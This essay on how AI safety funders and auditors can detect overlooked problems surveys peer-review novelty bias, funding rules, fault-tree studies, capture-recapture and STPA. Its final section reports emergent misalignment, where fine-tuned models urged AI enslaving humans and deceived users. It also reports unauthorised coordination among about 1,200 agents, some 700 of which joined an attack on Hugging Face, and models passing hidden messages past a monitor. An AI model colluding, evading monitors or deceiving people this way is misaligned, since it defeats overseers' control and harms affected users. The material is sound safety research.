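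Other things being equal, the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel on a ten-point scale. The penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), put the penalty at 4.5 percentile points for each standard deviation of novelty, or about seven places in a field of 150. Doubts about the novel projects' feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty.

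The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the researchers had full information only about applicants from the host university. Boudreau and colleagues think that reviewers misjudge ideas outside their knowledge, but because no one knows which proposals were good, they cannot rule out that very novel projects are worse on average. The result gives an AI safety funder reason to suspect that a proposal about an overlooked problem would score badly, but not to conclude that proposals with bad scores are about overlooked problems.

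Unusual work that does get published takes longer to be recognised. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed 1,056,936 papers from 2001 for 14 years. They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. Only 11 per cent of papers made a new combination. Highly novel papers had 40 per cent higher odds of becoming one of the most cited 1 per cent in their field than comparable papers with no new combinations. They were less likely to be in that group during their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to overtake the papers with no new combinations.

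This advantage is small in absolute terms. If an ordinary paper has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a big hit, 40 per cent higher odds raise that to about 1.4 per cent, so nearly all highly novel papers still fall short. The figures also leave out novel projects that never produced a paper. But many funders count citations after two or three years, so they will tend to cancel unusual work just before it gets noticed. Wang and colleagues also found that novel papers tend to become highly cited in other fields and not necessarily in their own. If an AI safety researcher discovers something an agenda has missed, her first readers might therefore be biologists or economists, while the people working on that agenda continue unchanged.

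Patient funding seems to change what researchers attempt. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of similarly accomplished scientists. One group was supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and gives researchers a great deal of freedom. The other had grants from the US National Institutes of Health, with short review cycles and deliverables set in advance. The Howard Hughes scientists produced influential papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in new directions. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher must believe "short-term failure will not be punished."

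However, the institute chose its scientists, and its selectors may have noticed promise that does not appear in a publication record. The scheme also combined long horizons with freedom and prestige, so we can't tell which mattered most. The study is good evidence that patient funding encourages exploration, but it provides little evidence about whether explorers find neglected problems, because a new direction in biology could be a new way to study a familiar disease.

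*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides the most direct evidence that a field's leaders can keep ideas out. It examines the subfields of eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After a scientist's death, their collaborators published much less in the subfield, while other people published more. A working-paper version covering 452 deaths estimated the average increase from non-collaborators at 8.6 per cent. These extra papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Because the scientists died early, the timing had little to do with whether their ideas had run out.

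So the leading researchers in a field can discourage good work without intending to. But according to Azoulay and colleagues, the newcomers often used ideas from elsewhere to tackle mainstream questions, which suggests that the fields had missed mainly methods and explanations. Newcomers also entered only where the surviving researchers were not too hostile, so the most closed subfields may have kept missing things.

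### AE Studio and the survey

AE Studio, a software consultancy, set up an AI safety programme to pursue neglected approaches. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the equivalent of 15 full-time people work on it and lists three papers. One is about "self-other overlap", which means training a model to represent itself and other people in more similar ways, in the hope that it will deceive them less. The idea is unusual and has roots in neuroscience, but deception was already among the most popular problems in the field. Another paper uses ideas from mechanics to describe how language models work.

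The third paper reports that language models describe having subjective experiences when they process references to themselves. This comes closest to a question most safety agendas leave out, how people should treat a system that might have experiences. Philosophers had raised that question long before, so the paper added evidence about current models rather than identifying a new problem. The programme's stated aim is to find methods that make AI both safer and more capable, so one would expect it to produce mainly solutions.

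AE Studio also surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024 to find out whether they thought the field was missing something. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, they generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. More than 55 per cent wanted the field to draw on more disciplines. In written comments, some described the community as small, insular and too dependent on a few leading thinkers, and some named brain-like AI as a neglected subject. However, when asked which kinds of research were promising, respondents preferred evaluations and interpretability, which were already popular, to more theoretical work.

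A reader who had abandoned the survey halfway argued that its respondents would be mostly junior people who valued their time less. He had found it long and full of questions that didn't interest him, and he expected established researchers to ignore a questionnaire from a little-known company. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of respondents had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for more than a year. It had also stated in its original report that 18 per cent led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The survey took about 15 minutes, and the company gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

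The donations roughly support the reply. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a total of just over $3,720. At $40 per person, that is about 93 people with current grants, or three quarters of the sample. Most respondents were therefore working researchers, but they may not have been typical. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, an online forum. The long list of their employers is weak evidence that the sample was representative, because one respondent is enough to add OpenAI or Anthropic to it. AE Studio also had an interest in the answer, which it acknowledged.

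Even with a perfect sample, we could not tell what a field is missing from respondents' belief that it covers its subject badly. Also, the question was about approaches, so a respondent could think coverage was poor and still believe that everyone knew all the problems.

### An incubator, a large fund and a small grant

Refine was a more deliberate attempt to produce unorthodox agendas. Adam Shimi ran it in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. It gave five people about three months to develop their own research directions instead of joining existing ones. Shimi later wrote about its lessons, and there was no second round. It produced no well-known example of a safety problem that the field had overlooked. One small programme is weak evidence either way, and three months is very little time if some omissions take years of different work to notice.

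The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is far larger. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The total available is £27 million, including money for later grants. The institute describes three of the funded projects, which as a group come from fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

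One project is Scientist AI, whose developers reject the common assumption that powerful AI will pursue goals. They plan to track where the system's information comes from and how far to trust it, and to have one component check the hypotheses that another proposes. These are precautions against the familiar problems of deception and hidden aims. In another project, the physicist Eva Silverstein and the neuroscientist Surya Ganguli are working on a procedure for adjusting a model's numbers during training. The procedure should follow a known probability distribution, so that people could better predict what kind of model they will get. Both projects aim to solve recognised problems in new ways.

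The third project seems more likely to turn up a new problem. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are studying what happens when people can design an AI system's memory, including what it forgets. Many human institutions rely on people remembering past dealings. If a developer can wipe one party's memory, a promise or threat made last week may no longer influence that party. An economist would probably ask about this sooner than a machine learning researcher. The project launched in July 2025, and UK AISI has so far announced only plans, so it is too early to say what it will find.

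Researchers from other disciplines may still share the field's assumptions. The institute judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. These are sensible criteria for spending public money, but someone who thinks alignment is the wrong way to frame the problem would struggle to show relevance and might not apply.

Future of Life Institute's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* (2023) describes a $220,000 grant to José Hernández-Orallo, less than 1 per cent of the Alignment Project's total. It was the grant aimed most directly at blind spots that come from assuming a particular kind of AI. He proposed to compare the risks of many kinds, including systems that only answer questions, systems that learn from demonstrations and systems inspired by the brain. He would also ask whether a very general system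 of limited ability is safer than a narrower but more capable one, and whether people should worry about AI becoming more general as well as more capable.

This research is about what could go wrong and does not start from one favoured solution. His group's survey of AI characteristics identifies the most specific omission found by researchers in any of these programmes, which is that reinforcement learning assumes an agent and its environment take turns. Nobody has shown that this assumption caused an accident or that pointing it out changed an agenda, so it isn't a confirmed example of a problem the mainstream missed. But it suggests that a funder looking for missing problems should ask researchers for them explicitly.

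### Is it worth the money?

Most unorthodox projects will fail. Supporters reply that a few successes can justify funding the rest, which is true only if success is not too rare. To use invented figures, if each of 60 projects independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing an important omission, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 per cent. If each has a 0.2 per cent chance, it is about 11 per cent. Nobody has data that could show which rate is closer to the truth for AI safety. The projects may also share assumptions, which would lower the chance further.

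An unorthodox project can reveal an overlooked problem even if its method fails. For example, a team that tries to build a safe system without human feedback may never get it to work, but may discover that nobody knows how to tell when such a system has misunderstood its task. Funders have to ask for these findings to benefit from them, because researchers usually report what their method achieved, and a grant officer who reads only those reports would record a failure.

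A more serious difficulty is that novel work may be recognized too late. Google DeepMind's agenda allows for very capable AI by 2030. If the pattern that Wang and colleagues found holds, a novel paper published in 2027 would only begin to overtake ordinary papers in citations around then. Funders can shorten the delay by reading the work themselves instead of waiting for citations, and a warning only needs to reach the right laboratory. Short timelines also make it less likely that a new technique will replace language models before then, so research on distant alternatives loses some of its value. They have much less effect on the chance that people will use existing techniques in new ways, which is how jailbreaks arose. Funders who expect powerful AI soon should therefore look for unorthodox work on products and uses that are a year or two away.

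Researchers may also neglect an approach because it is bad. Experts who score a strange proposal poorly may have seen a flaw that its author missed, and the studies of novelty don't rule this out. This is a good argument against funding proposals just because they are novel. A funder could instead ask each applicant which common assumption the work rejects, what safety problem would follow if the assumption failed, and what early result would show that the problem was not real. Applicants whose ideas are merely odd will struggle to answer the second question.

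### Choosing what reviewers dislike

An ordinary review panel may still reject good proposals. To get around this, funders can reserve part of their money for unorthodox work, let a single reviewer overrule a rejection, or draw lots. Denmark's Villum Foundation has kept applications anonymous and let individual reviewers save a favourite from rejection. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has chosen some exploratory grants at random from proposals that met a basic standard.

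The rule for selecting proposals can matter a lot. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, ten of them unorthodox, and can fund about 15. Five reviewers read each proposal. Each reviewer independently supports an ordinary proposal with probability 0.3 and an unorthodox one with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Unorthodox proposals funded, on average |
|---|---|
| At least three of five reviewers support it | 0.1 |
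| One supporter is enough, then a draw for 15 places | 0.8 |
| A draw among all 100 | 1.5 |
| Three of the 15 places reserved | 3 |

Under the majority rule, an ordinary proposal is about 19 times as likely to succeed as an unorthodox one, although each reviewer is only three times as likely to support it. If one supporter is enough, the ratio falls to about two. But about 79 proposals then qualify, and most are ordinary, so the funder still needs a way to choose among them.

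Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores, but disagreed about them no more than about the others. This is evidence against a view often held by people who favour the single-reviewer veto, who expect brilliant but strange ideas to divide a panel and so each have at least one passionate supporter. The veto may still help, because it lowers the number of supporters a proposal needs, but a reviewer with one veto may well use it on a conventional project by someone whose work resembles their own.

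The case for funding research by lottery is that reviewers' scores are very noisy. In the medical competition, differences between proposals explained only 26 per cent of the variation in scores. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals using only the reviewers closest to each subject, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150. Choosing at random among proposals near the cut-off would therefore be little worse than choosing by score. Shahar Avin added a funding body to Weisberg and Muldoon's kind of simulation and found that including some random choice beat peer review on large landscapes, where there is more left to discover. But a lottery can only pick unorthodox work as often as people propose it, and if reviewers first remove the weakest proposals, they may remove the unorthodox ones too.

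Reserving a share of funding helps unorthodox work the most, but it is also the easiest rule to abuse, because applicants will describe ordinary projects as radical to get the money. If an applicant claims to reject a common assumption, the funder can check that claim against published agendas, then let people who doubt the mainstream approach choose among the proposals that pass. The funder could also require every grant holder, orthodox or not, to file a dated list of problems that existing agendas omit. If the unorthodox researchers' lists later proved no better than the others', allowing for false alarms, the funder would have good reason to spend the reserved money on something else.

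## Can an auditor tell how much is still missing?

An auditor who has gathered missing problems from critics, premortems and unorthodox researchers still has to decide when to stop looking. If she has found 23 of the 25 problems an agenda omits, more searching is probably a waste of money, but if the agenda omits 200, she has hardly started. She could ask experts how complete her list looks, but they are bad at judging this. She could also estimate how many problems remain from how often separate auditors find the same one, though this estimate is least reliable when the auditors think alike.

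### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice what a diagram of risks leaves out. A fault tree begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. The failure here was a car that wouldn't start, and the full diagram had six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Each branch divided into more specific causes, such as lights left on. A seventh branch, "All Other Problems", had nothing under it.

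College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full diagram, and others saw one with three of the main branches missing. The instructions warned both groups that the branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Anyone who allowed for the missing branches should have added those branches' share to "other". The table gives the results from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same psychologists. It also covers a repeat of the study with professional car mechanics.

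| Group | People | Share given to "other" | Share needed to cover the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full diagram | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full diagram | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

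The students mostly attributed the missing branches' share of failures to the branches they could see. For example, those whose diagram had no starting, ignition or mischief branch blamed the battery for 43 per cent of failures, compared with 26 per cent among those who saw the full diagram. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail. An incomplete list of risks can therefore make a system look safer.

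The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. Their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. Mechanics who saw the full diagram gave the three branches a total of 38.1 percentage points. When those branches were removed, "other" rose by 15.5 points, so the mechanics recovered about 41 per cent of what was missing. Students with the same shortened diagram recovered about 16 per cent. The groups of mechanics were small, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. But the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing from a subject they worked on every day, and AI safety researchers have no comparable experience with kinds of AI that don't exist yet.

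The last column of the table comes from estimates by people who saw the full diagram, not from breakdown records. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depend on what the diagram includes, but it doesn't show how often cars fail for each reason.

### Why the missing branches go unnoticed

The obvious explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and "all other problems" brings few to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives. One was that the categories are ambiguous, so somebody might count a faulty starter under "battery" if the diagram has no better place for it. The other was that people find the diagram credible, since they might reasonably assume that whoever drew it had included the important causes. The results supported the explanation based on how easily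 examples come to mind, and showed that ambiguity made the problem worse. Credibility had no effect, although people had clear ideas about what a credible diagram should contain.

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still gave "other" too small a share. In another experiment in the paper, people who had to list more reasons for a failure gave "other" a smaller share than people who had to list fewer. Those with the longer task found it harder and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. People may do the same in a premortem. Later experiments suggested that this happens mainly to people who know little about the subject, while those who know more rely on the reasons they recall.

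A rival explanation is that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies in which probabilities leaned towards equal shares, including one with leading experts in decision analysis. The tendency was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication with 603 Americans, supported earlier work on the effect but found that it depended more on context than expected.

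A tendency to give each category an equal share can't fully explain the students' answers about the car. Their shortened diagrams had four categories, so an equal share was 25 per cent. If the students had started from the correct 47 or 61 per cent and adjusted towards 25, their answers would have stayed above 25, but they were 14 and 23 per cent. Most of the students probably didn't think of the missing causes.

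The equal-shares effect still matters when designing an audit, because the layout of a form can change the answers. Suppose a laboratory asks its researchers to divide total risk among ten named problems and "other". If it replaces "other" with three lines, for new kinds of system, new uses and new kinds of attacker, the three together will probably get a larger share than "other" did, whether or not the agenda has omitted anything. To check for this, the laboratory could give different versions of the form to different researchers. If the answers vary a lot with the version, they are not a useful measure of what is missing.

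### Counting what nobody has found

Biologists can estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second sample. If many animals in the second sample have marks, the first catch must have included a large part of the population. Software engineers have borrowed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it. A defect that two inspectors find independently counts as a recapture.

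Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, give the simplest formula. If one inspector finds n₁ defects, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂/m.

To apply this to an AI safety agenda, suppose one auditor lists 20 gaps and another lists 15, with 6 in common. (These figures are invented, as are those in all the examples that follow.) The estimated total is 20 × 15/6 = 50. Together the auditors have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29, so about 21 remain.

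Now suppose the auditors took the same courses and read the same forums, and so have 12 gaps in common. The estimate falls to 20 × 15/12 = 25. They have found 23, which leaves two, so the audit looks 92 per cent complete instead of 58. It looks more complete because the auditors think alike, even though the agenda hasn't changed and they have found six fewer gaps between them.

The formula assumes that the auditors work independently and that every gap is equally easy to find. If some gaps are harder to find than others, the estimate will be too low even when the auditors are independent. Suppose an agenda has 60 gaps, 30 easy to find and 30 hard, and each auditor has a 60 per cent chance of finding each easy gap and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. Each auditor finds 21 gaps on average, and they share about 11, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about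 40 instead of 60.

Capture-recapture is even less reliable for paradigm-dependent blind spots. A problem that neither auditor can think of appears on neither list, so the estimate would be the same whether the agenda had no such problems or a thousand. The method can only estimate how many problems remain of the kinds these auditors can find.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. Software inspectors can usually agree on whether something is a defect, but an auditor's gap may turn out not to be a problem. If five items on each list are mistakes, and none of them are among the six shared items, removing them leaves 15 and 10 gaps and lowers the estimated total from 50 to 25. Auditors with different specialities may also find few of the same gaps because they looked in different places. Somebody also has to decide whether "tests go out of date" and "models keep learning after release" are the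 same gap. If merging similar items raises the overlap from 6 to 8, the estimate drops from 50 to about 38.

### How well the estimates work in software

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on documents whose defects they already knew. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected requirements for a cash machine (17 pages, with 29 known defects), a parking garage and satellite ground software. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, a later study, also warns that the estimates can be much too low with too few inspectors.

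Briand and colleagues recommend a method called the jackknife when there are at least four inspectors. It allows for some defects being harder to find than others. If only one inspector found many of the defects, that suggests all of them missed many more. In its simplest form, the method therefore takes the total found so far and adds (k − 1)/k times the number of defects that only one inspector found, where k is the number of inspectors. If four auditors find 40 different gaps, 20 of which appear on only one list, the estimated total is 40 + 20 × 3/4 = 55.

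In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam tried to correct the low estimates by sorting the defects into groups and applying a factor based on experience. This improved the results, but nobody could calculate such a factor for AI safety, because it has no set of past agendas whose omissions are all known.

The error can go in either direction. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) used requirements documents that students had written for real projects, with naturally occurring defects. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed the field in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They found that most of the software research had evaluated the method, and they called for more experience of using it in practice.

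An auditor can still make limited use of capture-recapture. If similar auditors have checked their lists for mistakes and the lists still share few gaps, many more probably remain. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the auditors can stop. The laboratory could check a large overlap by adding an auditor from another field. If two alignment researchers share 12 gaps with each other but only two with a robotics engineer, their agreement may reflect their training more than the agenda.

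### What structured hazard analysis finds

Experts have overlooked dangers in expensive, carefully designed systems. Slovic and colleagues describe early failures of the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. Engineers have developed structured methods to find such problems before they happen.

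In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design piece by piece, combining words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with properties such as flow and pressure to identify possible deviations from the design. The team then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that control a system. Analysts ask how each command could cause harm if it were missing, came in the wrong situation, came too early or too late, or ended at the wrong moment.

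For example, if a monitor can pause an AI agent, one obvious danger is that it fails to do so while the agent steals data. A danger that is easier to overlook is that it pauses the agent halfway through a repair to a hospital's computers and leaves them unusable. An analyst using STPA has to consider both, then ask what incorrect or missing information could lead the monitor to make each mistake.

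To find out how complete such an analysis is, researchers need a list of hazards to check it against. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, describes a comparison that the Electric Power Research Institute ran on a nuclear plant's safety system. Specialists applied several methods, including HAZOP and STPA, without knowing that the system had had an accident. According to Leveson, only STPA identified what had gone wrong. The comparison was well designed because the analysts couldn't work backwards from the accident. But it checked the methods against only one accident, and the account comes from STPA's developer.

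In a 2015 experiment by Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, 21 students applied STPA and two older methods to systems such as train doors and anti-lock brakes. STPA produced more safety requirements but took beginners longer. An auditor can't tell from the number of requirements how many hazards all three methods missed.

Henry Potts and colleagues made a more revealing comparison of two other methods in 2014. They held two workshops on the risks at a clinic for patients taking blood thinners. One used a simpler relative of HAZOP and found 61 risks, while the other used a method based on listing possible failures and found 72. Fewer than half the risks on either list were on the other, and neither list overlapped much with the risks found through staff interviews and past investigations. With an overlap of 30, the highest whole number consistent with this, the capture-recapture formula gives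 a total of about 146 risks, of which the workshops together had found 103. The estimate has all the weaknesses described above, but it's hard to believe that either workshop came close to a complete list.

None of these studies gives a general figure for the share of real hazards that HAZOP or STPA finds. That share would also depend on the system. HAZOP teams look for departures from a design, so they need to know what the design is supposed to do. This is clear for a pipe, but much less so for a language model that people use for thousands of purposes.

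Mylius (2025) applied STPA to advanced AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He notes that the leading companies have published safety frameworks but don't describe a structured way of looking for hazards in detail. He concludes that STPA can identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss, and recommends using it to complement existing measures or check what they cover. He also thinks a systematic procedure would let language models do more of the work, which would reduce the human effort required.

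This is a good reason for companies to try the method, but it doesn't show how much STPA itself misses. The analysts begin by drawing the system and its controllers, so they can easily miss a danger from something they didn't draw. If they draw one agent and one monitor, for instance, they won't consider hundreds of agents that plan together through shared notes.

### Removing problems on purpose

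Researchers could test how well an audit method works by choosing five problems in a published agenda and deleting every mention of them, including the work meant to solve them. Some teams would use the audit method, and others would spend the same number of hours criticising the agenda in their own way. The researchers would then count how many of the five problems each team named. They would also give some teams the complete agenda, to see how often people report omissions that don't exist.

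Suppose unaided teams find 40 per cent of the removed problems and the method raises this to 60 per cent. If each team looked for only one problem, the researchers would need about 94 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If each team looked for five problems and the five results were independent, they would need about 19. But a team that finds one problem is more likely to find another. With a correlation of 0.2 between results within a team, they would need about 34.

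Briand and colleagues recount that Harlan Mills proposed a similar method for software, in which artificial defects are planted in a program before it is tested. If testers find 8 of 10 planted defects and 12 real ones, the program probably has about 15 real defects, provided that both kinds are equally easy to find. John Musa and colleagues objected that planted defects are much easier to find. If testers are only half as likely to find a real defect as a planted one, the estimate rises to about 30 real defects.

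The same objection applies to tests that remove known problems from an agenda. An experienced researcher who reads an agenda with no mention of deception will notice immediately, because most other agendas include it. She only has to remember a familiar problem, so noticing the gap doesn't show that she could think of a new one. The researchers running the test could reduce this advantage by removing problems that only a few specialists know and leaving those specialists off the teams. A method that failed even this test would be unlikely to find real blind spots, but one that passed might still miss them.

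### Auditing the past

A harder trial would give auditors an old agenda and only material from before a cut-off date. They might read the 2016 agenda about the cleaning robot and other papers published by the end of that year, then list what the agenda had missed. Judges who didn't know which method each team had used would compare the lists with problems that later arose, and count the catches and false alarms. This would test whether a method can find real omissions, including ones that were unfamiliar at the time.

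However, people in 2026 already know about chatbots and jailbreaks, and telling them to forget doesn't work very well. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the car experiment, found that people who knew how a historical event had turned out thought it had been more predictable, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had affected them. An auditor could honestly believe she had worked out the danger of conversational systems from the 2016 papers when she was remembering the news. People who know nothing about recent AI would be less influenced by hindsight, but they would struggle to understand the papers.

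The organisers can contaminate the trial too. If they choose which old papers the auditors read, they may include an obscure one because they know it turned out to be important. They should select the papers by a fixed rule, such as every paper from certain conferences in the previous two years, and choose the agenda before deciding which later problems count.

Language models have the same problem as people, because a current model was trained on text about what happened after 2016. Telling it to pretend otherwise may remove modern words from its answers without removing the knowledge that shapes them. Researchers could train a model only on older text, as Songrun He and colleagues did in 2025 to keep later information out of financial forecasts. But web pages with old dates may include later edits, and people who write new examples to teach the model how to criticise a plan may pass on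 what they know about later events.

Researchers can at least test whether information from after the cut-off has leaked into the model. Before the trial, they could list some later developments that nobody could reasonably have inferred from the old papers, such as which company released a popular product and when, and then ask the model to guess them. If it guessed right much more often than chance, information would have leaked, and its successful predictions of safety problems would be weak evidence that it can predict them from the old papers. Passing the check would not prove that nothing had leaked, because the model might have absorbed the general direction of events without the details.

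Nobody appears to have published either trial for an AI safety agenda. The torpedo experiment with premortems was close to the second trial, and it was easier to run because most engineers had never heard what happened with that fuse.

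## Were surprises in AI safety research predicted beforehand, and by what means?

AI systems have surprised safety researchers several times since 2024, and some people had given warnings beforehand, with recorded dates. Comparing the surprises with the warnings shows what kind of work the warnings came from, though it can't replace a controlled trial.

Three cases meet this section's criteria. Each concerns the behaviour of language models or agents built from them, became public in 2025 or 2026, and has a dated record of what some researchers expected beforehand. These criteria favour problems that attracted attention, and anyone choosing cases today knows how they turned out. Three cases are also too few to estimate how often surprises are predicted. Even if they were a random sample and somebody had predicted exactly one of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of surprises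 predicted would run from about 1 to 91 per cent.

### A narrow bad habit that spread

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues reported emergent misalignment. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On subjects unrelated to programming, the models then sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and deceived people.

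Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The apparent malicious intent behind the code therefore seems to have mattered more than its flaws. Even training a model to produce numbers with bad associations, such as 666, caused some misbehaviour.

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. It gave them a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones and asked how surprising each would be. In an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, Evans says the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the models' hostility to humans and mentions of Hitler.

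The survey is unusually good evidence of what experts expected, because they answered before they knew which results were real. When people later said the finding was obvious, Evans could point to the survey. But his summary omits how many researchers took part and how much more surprising they found the real results than the others.

Mowshowitz asked whether anyone had predicted the result. Colin Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but said he was still surprised. A paper from April 2024 had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. Mowshowitz thought this finding was consistent with the new result but didn't amount to a prediction of it.

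Another commentator mentioned the "Waluigi effect", an informal idea that teaching a model to play a good character also makes it easier to bring out that character's opposite. Of the three ideas, this one comes closest to the result, since the misbehaving models sounded like cartoon villains. But a researcher could not have worked out from it that training on insecure code would cause this behavior, while training on the same code for a security class would not. None of the three ideas was precise enough to count as a prediction.

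*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that the discovery was an accident. Betley's team had trained the models for an earlier project on whether language models can describe habits they have learned. The team asked the models, among other things, whether they were aligned with human values, and the models trained on insecure code gave themselves low scores. The team then decided to check whether those scores were accurate.

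Other researchers quickly began studying the subject. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes work at Imperial College London in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports produced misbehaviour more often than training on insecure code did.

Later studies have made it less clear what there was to predict. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to correct a model almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the responses. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could become misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a model can look misaligned when it has only become less capable, and that two models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can behave very differently. It therefore measures eight behaviours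 separately. A useful prediction in 2024 would have had to specify which behaviour would change and after what training.

Experts disagreed about whether the surprise was bad news. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, said he would not have predicted it and called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He reasoned that if a model's good qualities are so closely linked that damaging one damages the rest, training that strengthens one may also strengthen the others. He thought this might let people get more use out of AI before it became dangerous, though he called the idea extremely speculative.

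### Agents that acted together

The second warning also dates from February 2025. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact. Several agents might work together to overcome the safeguards on each of them. The paper recommended testing groups of agents for collusion and for the ability to override safeguards.

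METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with each other without authorisation, although the company had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's account is limited because its investigators had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records.

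The warning came 17 months before the attack and a developer could have acted on it, but it didn't match the attack exactly. Hammond and colleagues were mostly thinking of agents that people had deployed in the same place, such as a market or a road. They sorted failures partly by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and OpenAI wanted its agents to do neither. Their broad definition of collusion, unwanted cooperation between AI systems, does cover the attack. Still, a developer who read the paper might reasonably have thought that the solution was to keep agents apart.

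Hammond and colleagues discussed whether a group of agents could acquire goals or abilities that none of its members had. This part of the paper now looks the most relevant, but it was also the part they were least sure about. They called the idea somewhat speculative and said in a footnote that they knew of no example among advanced agents, or of any that posed an obvious risk. This makes the paper more useful as a record, because it shows that the problem was not yet evident when they wrote.

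The paper also lists 33 kinds of problem, from cyclic behaviour to extortion, so a fair count of its predictions would have to include any false alarms among the rest. Some entries were not predictions. For instance, pricing software had already raised profit margins at German petrol stations by 28 per cent in places where two stations competed, apparently because the programs had learned to keep prices high.

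Most of the ideas in Hammond and colleagues' work were older. They cite Jeffrey Mogul's 2006 work on misbehaviour that emerges in computer systems and Eric Drexler's 2022 work on collusion between AI systems. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues tested whether one language model could send another a hidden message while an equally capable model watched. GPT-2 could not, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time and GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time. This increase was a reason to test the next model. The warning therefore came from theory and experiments, and Hammond and colleagues organised it and added recommendations.

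Experts' expectations are harder to establish in this case because nobody ran a survey like the one by Betley's team. Hammond and colleagues say researchers had systematically underappreciated these risks, but people who write a long report on a subject usually think others neglect it. Ajeya Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), says she began METR's investigation with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of what had happened and found the incident far more severe than she had expected. But she already knew there had been an attack, so her surprise was about its scale and character, and we can't infer from it what she would have said a year earlier.

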